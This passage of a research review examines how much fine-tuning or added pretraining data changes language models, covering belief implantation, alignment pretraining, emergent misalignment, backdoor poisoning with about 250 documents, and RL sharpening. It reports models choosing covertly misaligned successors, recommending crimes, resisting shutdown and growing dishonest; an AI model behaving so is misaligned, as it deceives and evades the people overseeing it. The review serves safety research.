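Sutradhar and Roger also decoded the model's intermediate activations into words. Terms such as "false" and "wrong" appeared far less often than when the original model was given the same fact. This suggests that the model was not internally rejecting the fact, though it might instead have learned not to assess tagged statements. A further stage of reinforcement learning raised the belief rate on some tests, but that stage rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, so the higher rate is less trustworthy.

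The learning rate determined whether the effect stayed tied to the tag. At the rate the researchers chose, training did not make the model assert false facts when the tag was absent. Training at twice that rate did, although both rates produced the same level of belief with the tag after 64 steps.

They also found that training on one fact at a time weakened models' ability to tell real people, places and things from invented ones, while the tag method preserved most of that ability. They cite Apollo Research's *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, a 2026 LessWrong post, as further evidence that synthetic document fine-tuning can cause unrelated damage.

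### Exposure and depth compared

The amounts of text in these experiments differ enormously, largely because the researchers tested different kinds of change.

| Source | New text | Change reached |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 3 spaced exposures to one text | A surprising word spreads to related prompts |
| Pletenev and colleagues | 10 exposures per fact | Correct answers to the training questions |
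| Zhang and Wu | 1,000–10,000 abstracts | Strong topic and style preferences at the start of a text |
| Gu and colleagues | About 3,000 exposures per biography, at a 20% share in a 70-million-parameter model | Almost no recall |
| Yang and colleagues | 455 million tokens about 265 documents | 80% of the gain from having the documents at hand |
| Slocum and colleagues | 1–5 million tokens per claim | Belief begins to appear on direct questions |
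| Slocum and colleagues | 20 million tokens per claim | Belief that usually survives challenge, except for egregious claims |
| Sutradhar and Roger | About a million documents on 10,000 facts, then one sentence per new fact | Belief on simple questions, weaker under challenge |

Yang and colleagues used about 1.7 million tokens per document, which is close to what Slocum and colleagues needed before a model began to accept a single claim. But each document contained many facts, so the number of tokens per fact was much lower. The documents also contradicted little of what the model had already learned, and the multiple-choice questions did not test whether it would keep its answers when challenged.

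None of these experiments varied the length of pretraining while keeping the model and the new text the same. They show how much text was enough for particular models, but not whether those models would have needed more after ten times as much pretraining.

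## When does a small amount of data change behaviour broadly?

Slocum and colleagues needed at least a million tokens to make a model start accepting one false claim. Yet much smaller datasets can change how a model behaves on many subjects, including some that the data never mentions. These cases are the strongest evidence against the idea that new data mostly has little effect on a pretrained model.

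### Documents about how AI systems behave

The web contains a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive or disobey people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues at Geodesic Research tested whether a model trained on such writing does the same when prompted to act as an AI. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained them on 50 billion more tokens, and varied only the text about AI.

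For the test, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 questions based on articles, podcasts and textbook chapters about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The score is the share of questions on which the model picks the misaligned action, averaged over eight versions of the prompt.

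For the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, the team generated two sets of documents about AI systems in situations similar to those in the questions. The documents took forms such as news reports, research papers and film plots. The AI takes the aligned action in one set and the misaligned action in the other. Each set has about 2,800 documents per question. The 1,503 textbook questions had no matching documents.

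| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up about 1% of the training tokens. If every token had equal weight regardless of subject, 1% of text in which AI always behaves well would have lowered the rate only from 45% to about 44.6%. Counting only text on the same subject explains the result better. The team's deliberately broad filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and only a small part of that can have described an AI choosing between actions like these, so the new documents probably outnumbered the old ones on that subject.

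The improvement on the textbook questions shows that the models did more than memorise answers, although the same model wrote both sets of questions on similar themes. The change was fairly narrow, as scores for the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, hardly differed between the models. The team also tried about 880 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include a kind, loyal AI companion, but this worked much less well. They suspect that the main documents helped more because those documents resembled the test questions and because many of the tokens in stories describe plot and scenery.

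### Early or late

In further runs, the team added 500 million tokens of these documents either during midtraining or in a final stage of one billion tokens, where the other half was replayed midtraining data. The next table gives the rates on the article questions before and after the models went through the same post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant.

| Documents added | Synthetic tokens | Base model | After post-training |
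|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Aligned AI, throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Aligned AI, midtraining | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Aligned AI, final stage | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Misaligned AI, throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Misaligned AI, midtraining | 0.5 billion | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Misaligned AI, final stage | 0.5 billion | 73.5% | 45.7% |

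The final stage consisted of only about 240 parameter updates. Under the assumptions used earlier for continued pretraining, it would take about 29 H100-hours, or less than 0.2% of the compute for the base model. Yet it almost eliminated misaligned choices in the base model. After post-training, its effect was within 2 points of that of eleven times as many synthetic tokens spread throughout training, a difference about as large as the uncertainty from the wording of the prompts.

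Later updates tend to have more influence on the finished model, and the team raised the learning rate again for the final stage, to three quarters of its original peak. The late documents also made up half of the text instead of 1%. Because timing and concentration changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

The results only partly support an argument one reader made in an online discussion of the paper, that a quick dose of data has a superficial effect, midtraining a more thorough one, and data added throughout pretraining the most thorough. The base models show the opposite order. After post-training, the model that saw aligned documents throughout had the lowest rate of the three. Its behaviour was also more stable, since post-training had raised its rate by only 4 points, compared with 14 for the final-stage model. But the midtraining model had the highest rate.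 When the team repeated the comparison on filtered web text, the final-stage model did best, at 11.9% against 15.6% for the model that saw documents throughout. Inserting misaligned documents late also left a larger effect after post-training.

The model that saw misaligned documents throughout ended up with a lower misalignment rate after post-training than the model with no added documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that familiarity with bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. But this model's rate had already fallen sharply early in midtraining, while the share of misaligned documents stayed the same, and they could not explain that fall. They trained each model only once, so chance could account for some of these differences.

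The team also trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The rates stayed about the same, with no sign of the rebound that Ji and colleagues describe.

The models only had to choose between two printed actions, which is easier than acting well over a long task, and they were too weak for more realistic tests. Their post-training did not include reinforcement learning, which developers of leading models now use heavily. Even the final stage was not small relative to the test. It contained about 250 documents for each article question, if the team drew them evenly.

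### Emergent misalignment

In those experiments, the documents described the behaviour that the test measured. Betley and colleagues (2025) found a much more surprising change. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had security flaws. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. If each example has about 500 tokens, the dataset has about 3 million tokens.

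In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions with correct answers, obviously wrong answers and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

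The effect also occurs with reinforcement learning, where the model has no example answers to imitate. Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers, and it became misaligned in many of the subjects they tried, even though a reward carries far less information than a written answer.

The proportion of bad examples in the fine-tuning data matters. With the total fixed at 6,000 examples, GPT-4o became misaligned when 25% of the health answers were wrong, whereas code had to be 75% insecure to produce even a mild effect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful and harmless conversations mostly confined the misalignment to contexts that resembled the insecure code. DeepSeek-V3.1 appeared aligned on the standard questions at every mixing ratio, but under a system prompt about coding, it gave more misaligned answers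 as the share of insecure code increased. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 behaved similarly. A test without such contexts would therefore wrongly suggest that the added conversations had removed the misalignment.

According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), researchers have reproduced emergent misalignment in several model families and with methods ranging from full fine-tuning to rank-1 LoRA. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared training on insecure code with training on secure code in four large models, including the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. Alignment scores fell in all four models after training on insecure code.

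The evidence on model size is mixed. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined 12 models and found consistent emergent misalignment in those above 200 billion parameters but not in those below 70 billion. But Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. The 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Alignment Pretraining* also became misaligned after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Differences in datasets, training settings and measures probably explain part of the disagreement.

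If larger models are more susceptible, that is the opposite of what the counting argument predicts, because larger models usually have more pretraining data. But these studies did not vary the amount of pretraining data separately from model size, and larger models may generalise more from the same examples.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, training on 5.5 billion tokens about well-behaved AI lowered a model's rate of misaligned choices to 9%. But that model was not reliably more resistant than the paper's other models to later fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad advice.

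The form of the data also affects whether fine-tuning changes behaviour broadly. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text that strongly activated the internal features involved in emergent misalignment, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on generated questions and answers based on the same content did. A plausible explanation is that an answer in the usual chat format shows how the assistant itself behaves, rather than how a villain in a story does.

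### Odd generalisation from narrow data

Betley and colleagues later found that fine-tuning a model on outdated names for birds can make it answer as if it were the nineteenth century. Similar effects can occur by accident. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that a dataset of business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. Anthropic discovered this only after releasing the model.

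Ye and colleagues searched automatically for many more examples. They looked for datasets of about 150 ordinary-looking questions and answers that would give a model one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as acting distressed or speaking like someone from the nineteenth century. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on each of 9,119 candidate datasets, and 6,575 of them made the model show the chosen behaviour more often than normal. One of these consists of everyday questions with no obvious connection to distress, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

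Of the 6,575 datasets, 72% also raised the behaviour in all five other Qwen and Llama models that the team fine-tuned, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters. People struggled to foresee the side effects. Machine-learning researchers who read some of the datasets named a behaviour that the data would cause in 63% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Chance was that high because most datasets caused several of the eight behaviours. For example, two thirds of the datasets in the human study made the model more likely to resist being shut down. Ye and colleagues think this happened because fine-tuned models engage with such questions, while the original model often gives a disclaimer or a stock refusal. Some of the side effects may therefore come from a general loss of caution and have little to do with the particular examples.

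The number of datasets is also a poor guide to how often ordinary fine-tuning has such effects, because the team searched for datasets that had them. The behaviours often remained uncommon even after training, and some disappeared when the team trained on the same data again. Still, the results show that 150 examples can measurably change behaviour outside their subject, and the transfer between models suggests that many of the effects are not due to chance.

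### A near-constant number of documents

The experiment that most directly contradicts the counting argument is about *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that appear only after a particular phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents scattered through the corpus. They gave larger models proportionally more ordinary text, at the usual compute-optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount, and ran every combination with three random seeds.

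The backdoor worked in every size of model with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model, compared with 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter model at its usual amount of data.

In these experiments, T, the amount of new data needed, did not grow in proportion to D, the amount of other training data. At 6 billion tokens, 100 documents were too few, so proportional growth would require more than 400 documents at 24 billion tokens and more than 4,300 at 260 billion. In both cases, 250 were enough. The comparison between 6 billion and 24 billion tokens is especially useful because both models had 600 million parameters. T may still increase more slowly than D, since the team tried only three numbers of documents and varied the data for a single model size by a factor of four.

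The team got similar results in other settings. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from halfway through its pretraining, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with varying amounts of clean data. In both cases, the backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of planted examples and much less on their share of the data. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor in the Pythia model, and how quickly it weakened depended on how the team had originally mixed the data.

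In the main experiment, the models trained on the planted documents mixed with everything else, which is the situation the counting argument describes best. The argument fails there if it counts all tokens, but it holds if it counts only the relevant context. If a phrase appears almost nowhere else in the corpus, there is almost no old data to outweigh, however large the corpus is, so the model only needs enough examples to learn what to associate with the phrase.

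In Gu and colleagues' experiments, a small model failed to learn biographies despite thousands of exposures. Backdoors are probably easier to learn because there is less to store. A backdoor is one simple rule, so it takes up very little capacity and may be worth learning even if it is rarely useful.

### Behaviours that were already available

In all these cases, the model could already produce the behaviour, or something close to it, before the new data made it common. The clearest evidence comes from changing a model's activations without training it. Wang and colleagues found a direction in GPT-4o's activations that responds to morally questionable characters in ordinary text. When they added this direction to the original model's activations, the model gave misaligned answers in the style of a comic villain. Subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed their bad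 answers. Vetter and colleagues used the same method on models that had received no bad training and raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62%.

Emergent misalignment is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. About 120 examples reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, reduced them to 0.5%. So few examples could hardly have taught a model from scratch how to behave well across dozens of subjects, and most of what it had learned about behaving well must have survived the first fine-tuning. But the reversal was not complete. Some kinds of bad behaviour had not returned to their original level when the experiment ended, and the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained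 on secure code.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning and used them to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. This also suggests that the result of fine-tuning depends heavily on what the model has already learned.

Choosing between available behaviours takes little information. In *Alignment Pretraining*, each question lists both actions, and the model trained without added documents already picked the aligned one 55% of the time. If we treat the average as a single probability, going from 55% to 91% shifts the log-odds by 3 bits, and the final-stage model's 99% is a shift of 6.5 bits. Reweighting existing hypotheses can produce this kind of change with few documents. The models received far more evidence than an ideal Bayesian would need, but the rates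 usually settled early in midtraining, so Tice and colleagues think much less data might have been enough.

Reweighting may not be the whole explanation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* argues that fine-tuning on insecure code does more than shift probability from one character to another. The training method also matters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that, in a 32-billion-parameter model, LoRA training on insecure code drew on an existing misaligned persona, while full fine-tuning on the same data did not.

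Backdoors are a partial exception too. The model has to learn the connection between a phrase and a behaviour, because it could not have chosen that connection from what it already knew. But it may already know the behaviour. In the Pythia experiments, for instance, the planted documents taught the model to switch from English to German after the phrase, but they did not have to teach it German from scratch.

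### Why the world picture stays mostly the same

A list of old bird names contains no information about nineteenth-century steamships, medicine or politics. If a model trained on the list starts to discuss these subjects as someone from that period might, it must be using what it learned in pretraining. The new data changes which part of that knowledge the model uses to answer, and the change can be broad only because the model already learned so much about the period.

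The model probably also learns the link between insecure code and other bad behaviour during pretraining. According to Wang and colleagues, the model gets better at predicting the insecure code by making a character who does several kinds of harm more likely, which also makes the character's other habits more likely. The model therefore did not have to learn from six thousand coding answers what a Ponzi scheme is or why a villain might recommend one.

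Changing what a model believes about the world took much more data in the experiments by Yang and colleagues and by Slocum and colleagues. The new documents had to supply the facts and many of their consequences, because the models had learned either little about them or the opposite during pretraining.

The experiments on small datasets mostly measured how a model answers questions about itself, gives advice or chooses between actions. They rarely tested whether its knowledge of other subjects had changed. *Alignment Pretraining* did include general tests of knowledge and reasoning, on which the models trained on documents about aligned AI averaged 2 to 4 points lower after post-training. This modest loss of ability does not suggest that the models had formed different beliefs about the world outside AI.

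## What changes inside the model?

A model could add a new fact to its existing representation of the world, or store it separately, where only one kind of question retrieves it. To tell which happened, researchers need to know what the correct representation would look like, and nobody knows that for ordinary text. Park (2026) avoided this problem in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* by training small transformers on a world whose layout is known, the positions of 5,075 real cities on a flat map.

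### Adding cities to a learned map

The training text identified each city by a random number and never gave its coordinates. It consisted of solved geometry problems such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769", which gives the distance between two cities. Six other tasks covered angles, compass directions, triangle areas, perimeters, whether a city lies inside a shape, and whether two line segments cross.

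To read out the map, Park recorded the model's activations as it processed a city's number, which gave a list h of 256 values for each city. A linear probe then estimated the city's position:

x = w₁ · h + b₁ and y = w₂ · h + b₂

Park fitted the probe's constants on some cities and tested it on others. If the same formula works on those too, the model must have arranged its cities in an orderly way, since the cities' numbers are random and unrelated to their locations. In a model trained on all seven tasks, just plotting the activations along the directions in which they varied most produced a recognisable world map.

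In models trained on one task, the arrangement of the cities in the internal representation barely changed after the first 15% of training, although the loss kept falling and accuracy kept rising. A model's outputs can therefore improve for a long time with little change in the underlying representation.

Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, collectively called Atlantis, and fine-tuned the seven-task model on 100,000 problems from a single task, each involving at least one new city. The data also included 20,000 old problems as replay. The new problems did not contradict the old ones, so a model with one shared map could have learned the new positions from one task and used them in all the others.

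After fine-tuning on angles, the model did much better on Atlantis in the other tasks too, but after fine-tuning on distances, it could use the new cities only for distances.

Adding distance problems could even undo the benefit of other data. Park fine-tuned the model on all 21 pairs of tasks and expected each pair to work at least as well as the better of its two tasks alone, but pairs that included distance fell short. Park also fitted a probe on 4,000 of the original cities and applied it to Atlantis. The probe's errors were nearly ten times as large with distance problems in the fine-tuning data as without them.

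Park calls distance a *divergent* task. Among models trained from scratch on one task each, the distance model's arrangement of cities was the least like the others. Models trained on two tasks had much more similar arrangements, even when they shared no task. The seven-task model seemed to use a single map for all its tasks, so it is puzzling that distance still caused problems in fine-tuning. Park hypothesizes that training on distances stores the new cities in activation directions that the other tasks do not use. The model could still calculate distances to Atlantis, so it must have stored something about where those cities were.

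Each new city appeared in at least 1,000 distance problems on average, compared with about 400 for an original city in the pretraining set, so a lack of data does not explain the failure. A model that had Atlantis in its data from the start placed it correctly, so the location was not too difficult to learn either. With the same number of examples, training on another task added the new cities to the model's map, but training on distances did not.

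Park describes the findings as correlational. Only one of the seven tasks was clearly divergent, so the experiment gives little idea of how common such tasks are in ordinary text. The models were also tiny, though a version with about four times as many parameters had the same problem. Allen-Zhu and Li's models likewise recited biographies they could not answer questions about, which suggests that the form of the new data matters in more than one setting.

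### A shift that appears everywhere

Fine-tuning can also change a model's activations on text unrelated to the new data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents. One had come to favour cats after training on sequences of numbers, and the rest either gave harmful advice or kept a word secret in a guessing game.

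The team ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of web text and calculated

δ = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

for each of the first five tokens, in the middle layer. They then used a prompt that makes a model translate an activation into words. Between 20% and 80% of the top twenty words for δ were relevant to the fine-tuning data. When they added a multiple of δ to a model's activations as it wrote, its answers resembled that data. Asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on false baking advice began to describe a method for making cakes.

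To check that they were not reading too much into the words, the researchers gave these results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had learned. GPT-5 identified the general subject for 91% of the models when it had the results and asked each model five questions. Without the results, it identified the subject for 39%, even with fifty questions.

A shift like this can be present everywhere without reorganising anything. If fine-tuning adds the same δ to the activations h₁ and h₂ of two texts, the difference between them stays the same:

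(h₁ + δ) − (h₂ + δ) = h₁ − h₂

In Park's experiment, such a change would slide the whole map sideways and leave every city in the same place relative to the others.

The effect on outputs would still vary with context. Suppose the shift raises the score of "cake" by 2 nats and leaves other words alone. Where "cake" had a probability of one in a million, it now has about seven in a million, and no reader would notice. Where it had a probability of 10%, it now has 45%. (Real shifts pass through many further layers, so their effect is less uniform than this.)

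Minder and colleagues think the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by always representing "baking". To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the original model's. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they tried. The loss on ordinary web text fell in two of them, so the shift had been hurting those models' general predictions.

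Mixing in ordinary text removed most of the trace. Adding one web document for every ten synthetic ones weakened it considerably, and with equal amounts of each, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the subject. In one small Llama model, the extra text also weakened belief in the implanted facts. Broad chat training left little or no trace. The constant shift is therefore typical of narrow datasets. Fine-tuning may also cause changes that differ from one text to the next, which averaging over texts would hide.

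### How large is the change in the weights?

One way to measure a change in a model's weights is to count how many numbers a developer has to adjust to produce it. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, restricted fine-tuning to

θ = θ₀ + P · z

where θ₀ is the list of pretrained parameters, z is a short list of d adjustable numbers and P is a fixed random projection that spreads them over all the parameters. The *intrinsic dimension* of a task is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the score from ordinary fine-tuning.

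Tuning 207 numbers was enough for RoBERTa-Large, a model with about 355 million parameters, to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing, and tuning 774 was enough for a similar task with questions. Given the pretrained model, the first task therefore takes less than a kilobyte to specify.

The researchers also pretrained a smaller RoBERTa model and found that the intrinsic dimension of six tasks fell steadily as training went on. Larger models tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions too. By this measure, pretraining made the models easier to adapt, the opposite of what the counting argument predicts. But these were old models and simple classification tasks, and the 90% threshold is lenient when guessing already gets many answers right. The method also counts adjustable numbers rather than training examples.

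Fine-tuning can change every weight in the network even when the intrinsic dimension is low, because the projection spreads each adjustable number over all the weights.

LoRA limits the change differently, by adding the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix W:

W′ = W + A · B

The rank of an update is the number of independent directions in the layer's input that it can respond to. A rank-1 update responds to one direction and always pushes the layer's output along the same line. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 16, A and B together have about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in W.

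In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics to test how much this restriction limits learning. After 20 billion tokens of Python, the model trained with ordinary fine-tuning solved 26.3% of a set of programming problems. The best LoRA model, with a rank of 256, solved 22.4%, about as many as the ordinary fine-tuned model had solved after 4 billion tokens. With 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers, LoRA with a rank of 256 matched ordinary fine-tuning, while a rank of 16 fell well short.

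The LoRA models usually forgot less. After the Python training, the average score on three tests of general reasoning was 61.7% with LoRA and 54.5% with ordinary fine-tuning. After training on mathematical web pages, the two methods hardly differed. But *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) finds that some LoRA settings cause more forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning, even when scores on the new task are nearly identical.

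Biderman and colleagues measured the rank of the change that ordinary fine-tuning makes. After only 250 million tokens of code, capturing 90% of the variation in the change took 10 to 100 times the usual LoRA rank, and the required rank grew with more data. They caution that a low-rank solution may exist even if training does not usually find it. Adding a little random noise to a matrix also produces a high-rank change, so high rank is not evidence that the model has learned a lot.

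Counting the changed weights can also mislead. Earlier researchers found that reinforcement learning left most weights unchanged. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) attributes this to rounding. Models often store weights in a 16-bit format that cannot record changes smaller than about 0.2% of a weight's value. When the team repeated the training with 32-bit numbers, the models performed the same, but the updates were no longer sparse.

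### From weights to representations

How much a small weight change alters a layer's output depends on the input. Suppose a layer's weights are a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of random numbers, and the change has an overall size of 1% of the matrix. If the change is spread randomly over the whole matrix, it alters the output by about 1% for any input. If it is rank-1, it still alters the output by about 1% for a typical input, but by 64% for an input that points in exactly the right direction, which is 1% multiplied by the square root of 4,096. A small change can therefore barely affect nearly all of a model's representations while drastically altering a few.

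A large change in the weights may have little effect if the inputs rarely point in the directions that the change affects. The same size of change can also do more damage to a model that was pretrained for longer, as Springer and colleagues found when they added random noise to the weights.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared several measures of change in a small network that had learned to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones and recorded how much worse it became at recognising clothing. Measures of weight change explained 34–58% of the variation in this forgetting, and measures of activation change explained 52–55%. The KL divergence between the network's old and new predictions on the digit task explained 96%.

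The size of a weight change is a poor guide to what a model has lost, at least in this toy network. In language models, KL divergence on the new task still explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. But it doesn't measure changes in representations, because two models can have nearly the same outputs and very different activations, as Nielsen and colleagues proved.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

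Reinforcement learning only scores what the model already writes, so the starting distribution influences the result more directly than in supervised fine-tuning. With a KL penalty, training tries to maximise the average reward minus β times the divergence from the pretrained model:

Σ π′(x) · r(x) − β · Σ π′(x) · log[π′(x) / π(x)]

Here π(x) is the old probability of answer x, π′(x) is the new one and r(x) is the reward. At the maximum, moving a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. The derivative with respect to π′(x),

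r(x) − β · log[π′(x) / π(x)] − β

must therefore have the same value for every answer. Solving for π′(x) gives the formula from *Conditioning Prompts and Fine Tuning*:

π′(x) = π(x) · exp(r(x) / β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns nothing, and let p be the total probability of all correct answers before training. Then

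p′ = p · exp(1/β) / [1 − p + p · exp(1/β)]

The table gives the probability of a correct answer at the optimum.

| Before training | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 23% | 99.96% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.27% | 96% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0003% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 1 in a trillion | about 0 | 0.000002% | 0.05% |

When β is 0.1, the reward is ten times β. That is enough to raise a success rate of one in a thousand to near certainty, but it raises a rate of one in a million to only about 2%. Raising a rate of one in a trillion to 50% would take a reward almost 28 times β.

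The relevant probability is the combined probability of all correct answers, because a problem usually has a vast number of them. Any single long answer is extremely improbable. If each of its 1,000 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole text has a probability of about 10^−46.

A developer can weaken the old distribution's influence by using the trained model as the new reference and training again. Ten rounds at β = 1 have the same optimum as one round at β = 0.1.

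Training may never reach the optimum if successes are too rare. When a model succeeds once in a million attempts, 10,000 attempts have only a 1% chance of including a success to reinforce. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems, and the reward raised the success rate on a problem only after the model had solved that problem at least once.

### Staying close without a penalty

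Reinforcement learning tends to stay near the original distribution even without the KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They used either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning without this penalty, and tried dozens of settings for each. At the same performance on the new task, the reinforcement-learning models kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while the supervised ones lost a good deal. They found a similar result with a robot-control model.

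Suppose a model gives three correct answers probabilities of 6%, 3% and 1%, with the other 90% on wrong answers. Keeping only the correct answers and rescaling gives 60%, 30% and 10%. The KL divergence of this new distribution from the old one is log(1/0.1), or 2.3 nats, which is the lowest possible for a distribution that is always correct. A supervised dataset that contained only the third answer would push the model towards always giving that answer, which would also score 100% but at a divergence of 4.6 nats.

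Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the closest such solution. Their experiments also indicate that the source of the training answers is what matters. Training a model on its own correct answers worked much like full reinforcement learning, whereas a method that used other models' right and wrong answers behaved like supervised fine-tuning. In the digit network, supervised training on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

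This kind of resistance to change doesn't depend on the number of pretraining tokens. The old distribution matters because training reinforces answers that come from it. Most of the evidence comes from one 3-billion-parameter model, and the team leaves open whether the pattern holds for frontier models.

### New abilities or sharper old ones

If reinforcement learning works by reweighting a model's own answers, it may never give the model an ability that it lacked. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

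pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 80% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 11% to 40%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' lead. The team read the base model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest school mathematics questions it had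 solved, and found at least one answer with valid reasoning for 24 of the questions.

A model could solve more problems after training on a stronger model's solutions, which can contain steps it would almost never have written itself. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, so it does little damage to old abilities but is also slow to add new ones.

Yang looked at single attempts by 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, comparing each model with the one its developers had started reinforcement learning from. The starting models already wrote long chains of reasoning. Yang divided each change in score into three parts: finishing an answer before reaching the length limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts.

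When the length limit was short, 82% of the change came from finishing answers within it. With enough room to answer, most of the gain came from being right more often. Newly solvable problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and 3.5% still counted as newly solvable after further attempts or a reading of the solutions. A model that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about two times in three, so eight attempts are a weak test of what a model cannot do. With more attempts, even fewer problems would probably have counted as newly solvable.

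Sharpening can take very little data. Yang cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning on one example produced most of the gain that a full dataset did. This result makes more sense if training mostly makes a model use methods it already has.

Other researchers think the limit is less strict. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the debate unresolved. It describes the view that enough training on novel tasks can lead a model to new solutions, and suggests that this is most likely on problems just beyond what the model can already solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can go beyond the base model if it follows a curriculum.

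The KL formula is compatible with this view, because a model uses the same parameters for every problem. Suppose a hard problem needs two methods, and the model uses each correctly once in a thousand attempts. If the two are independent, the model solves the hard problem once in a million attempts, and training will probably never reward it for doing so. But it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts on easier problems that need only one of the methods. If practice on those problems raises the success rate of each method to 90%, the model will solve the hard problem 81% of the time. For a user, the model can now do something it practically never did before, though whether this is a new ability is partly a matter of definition, since both methods were in the original distribution.

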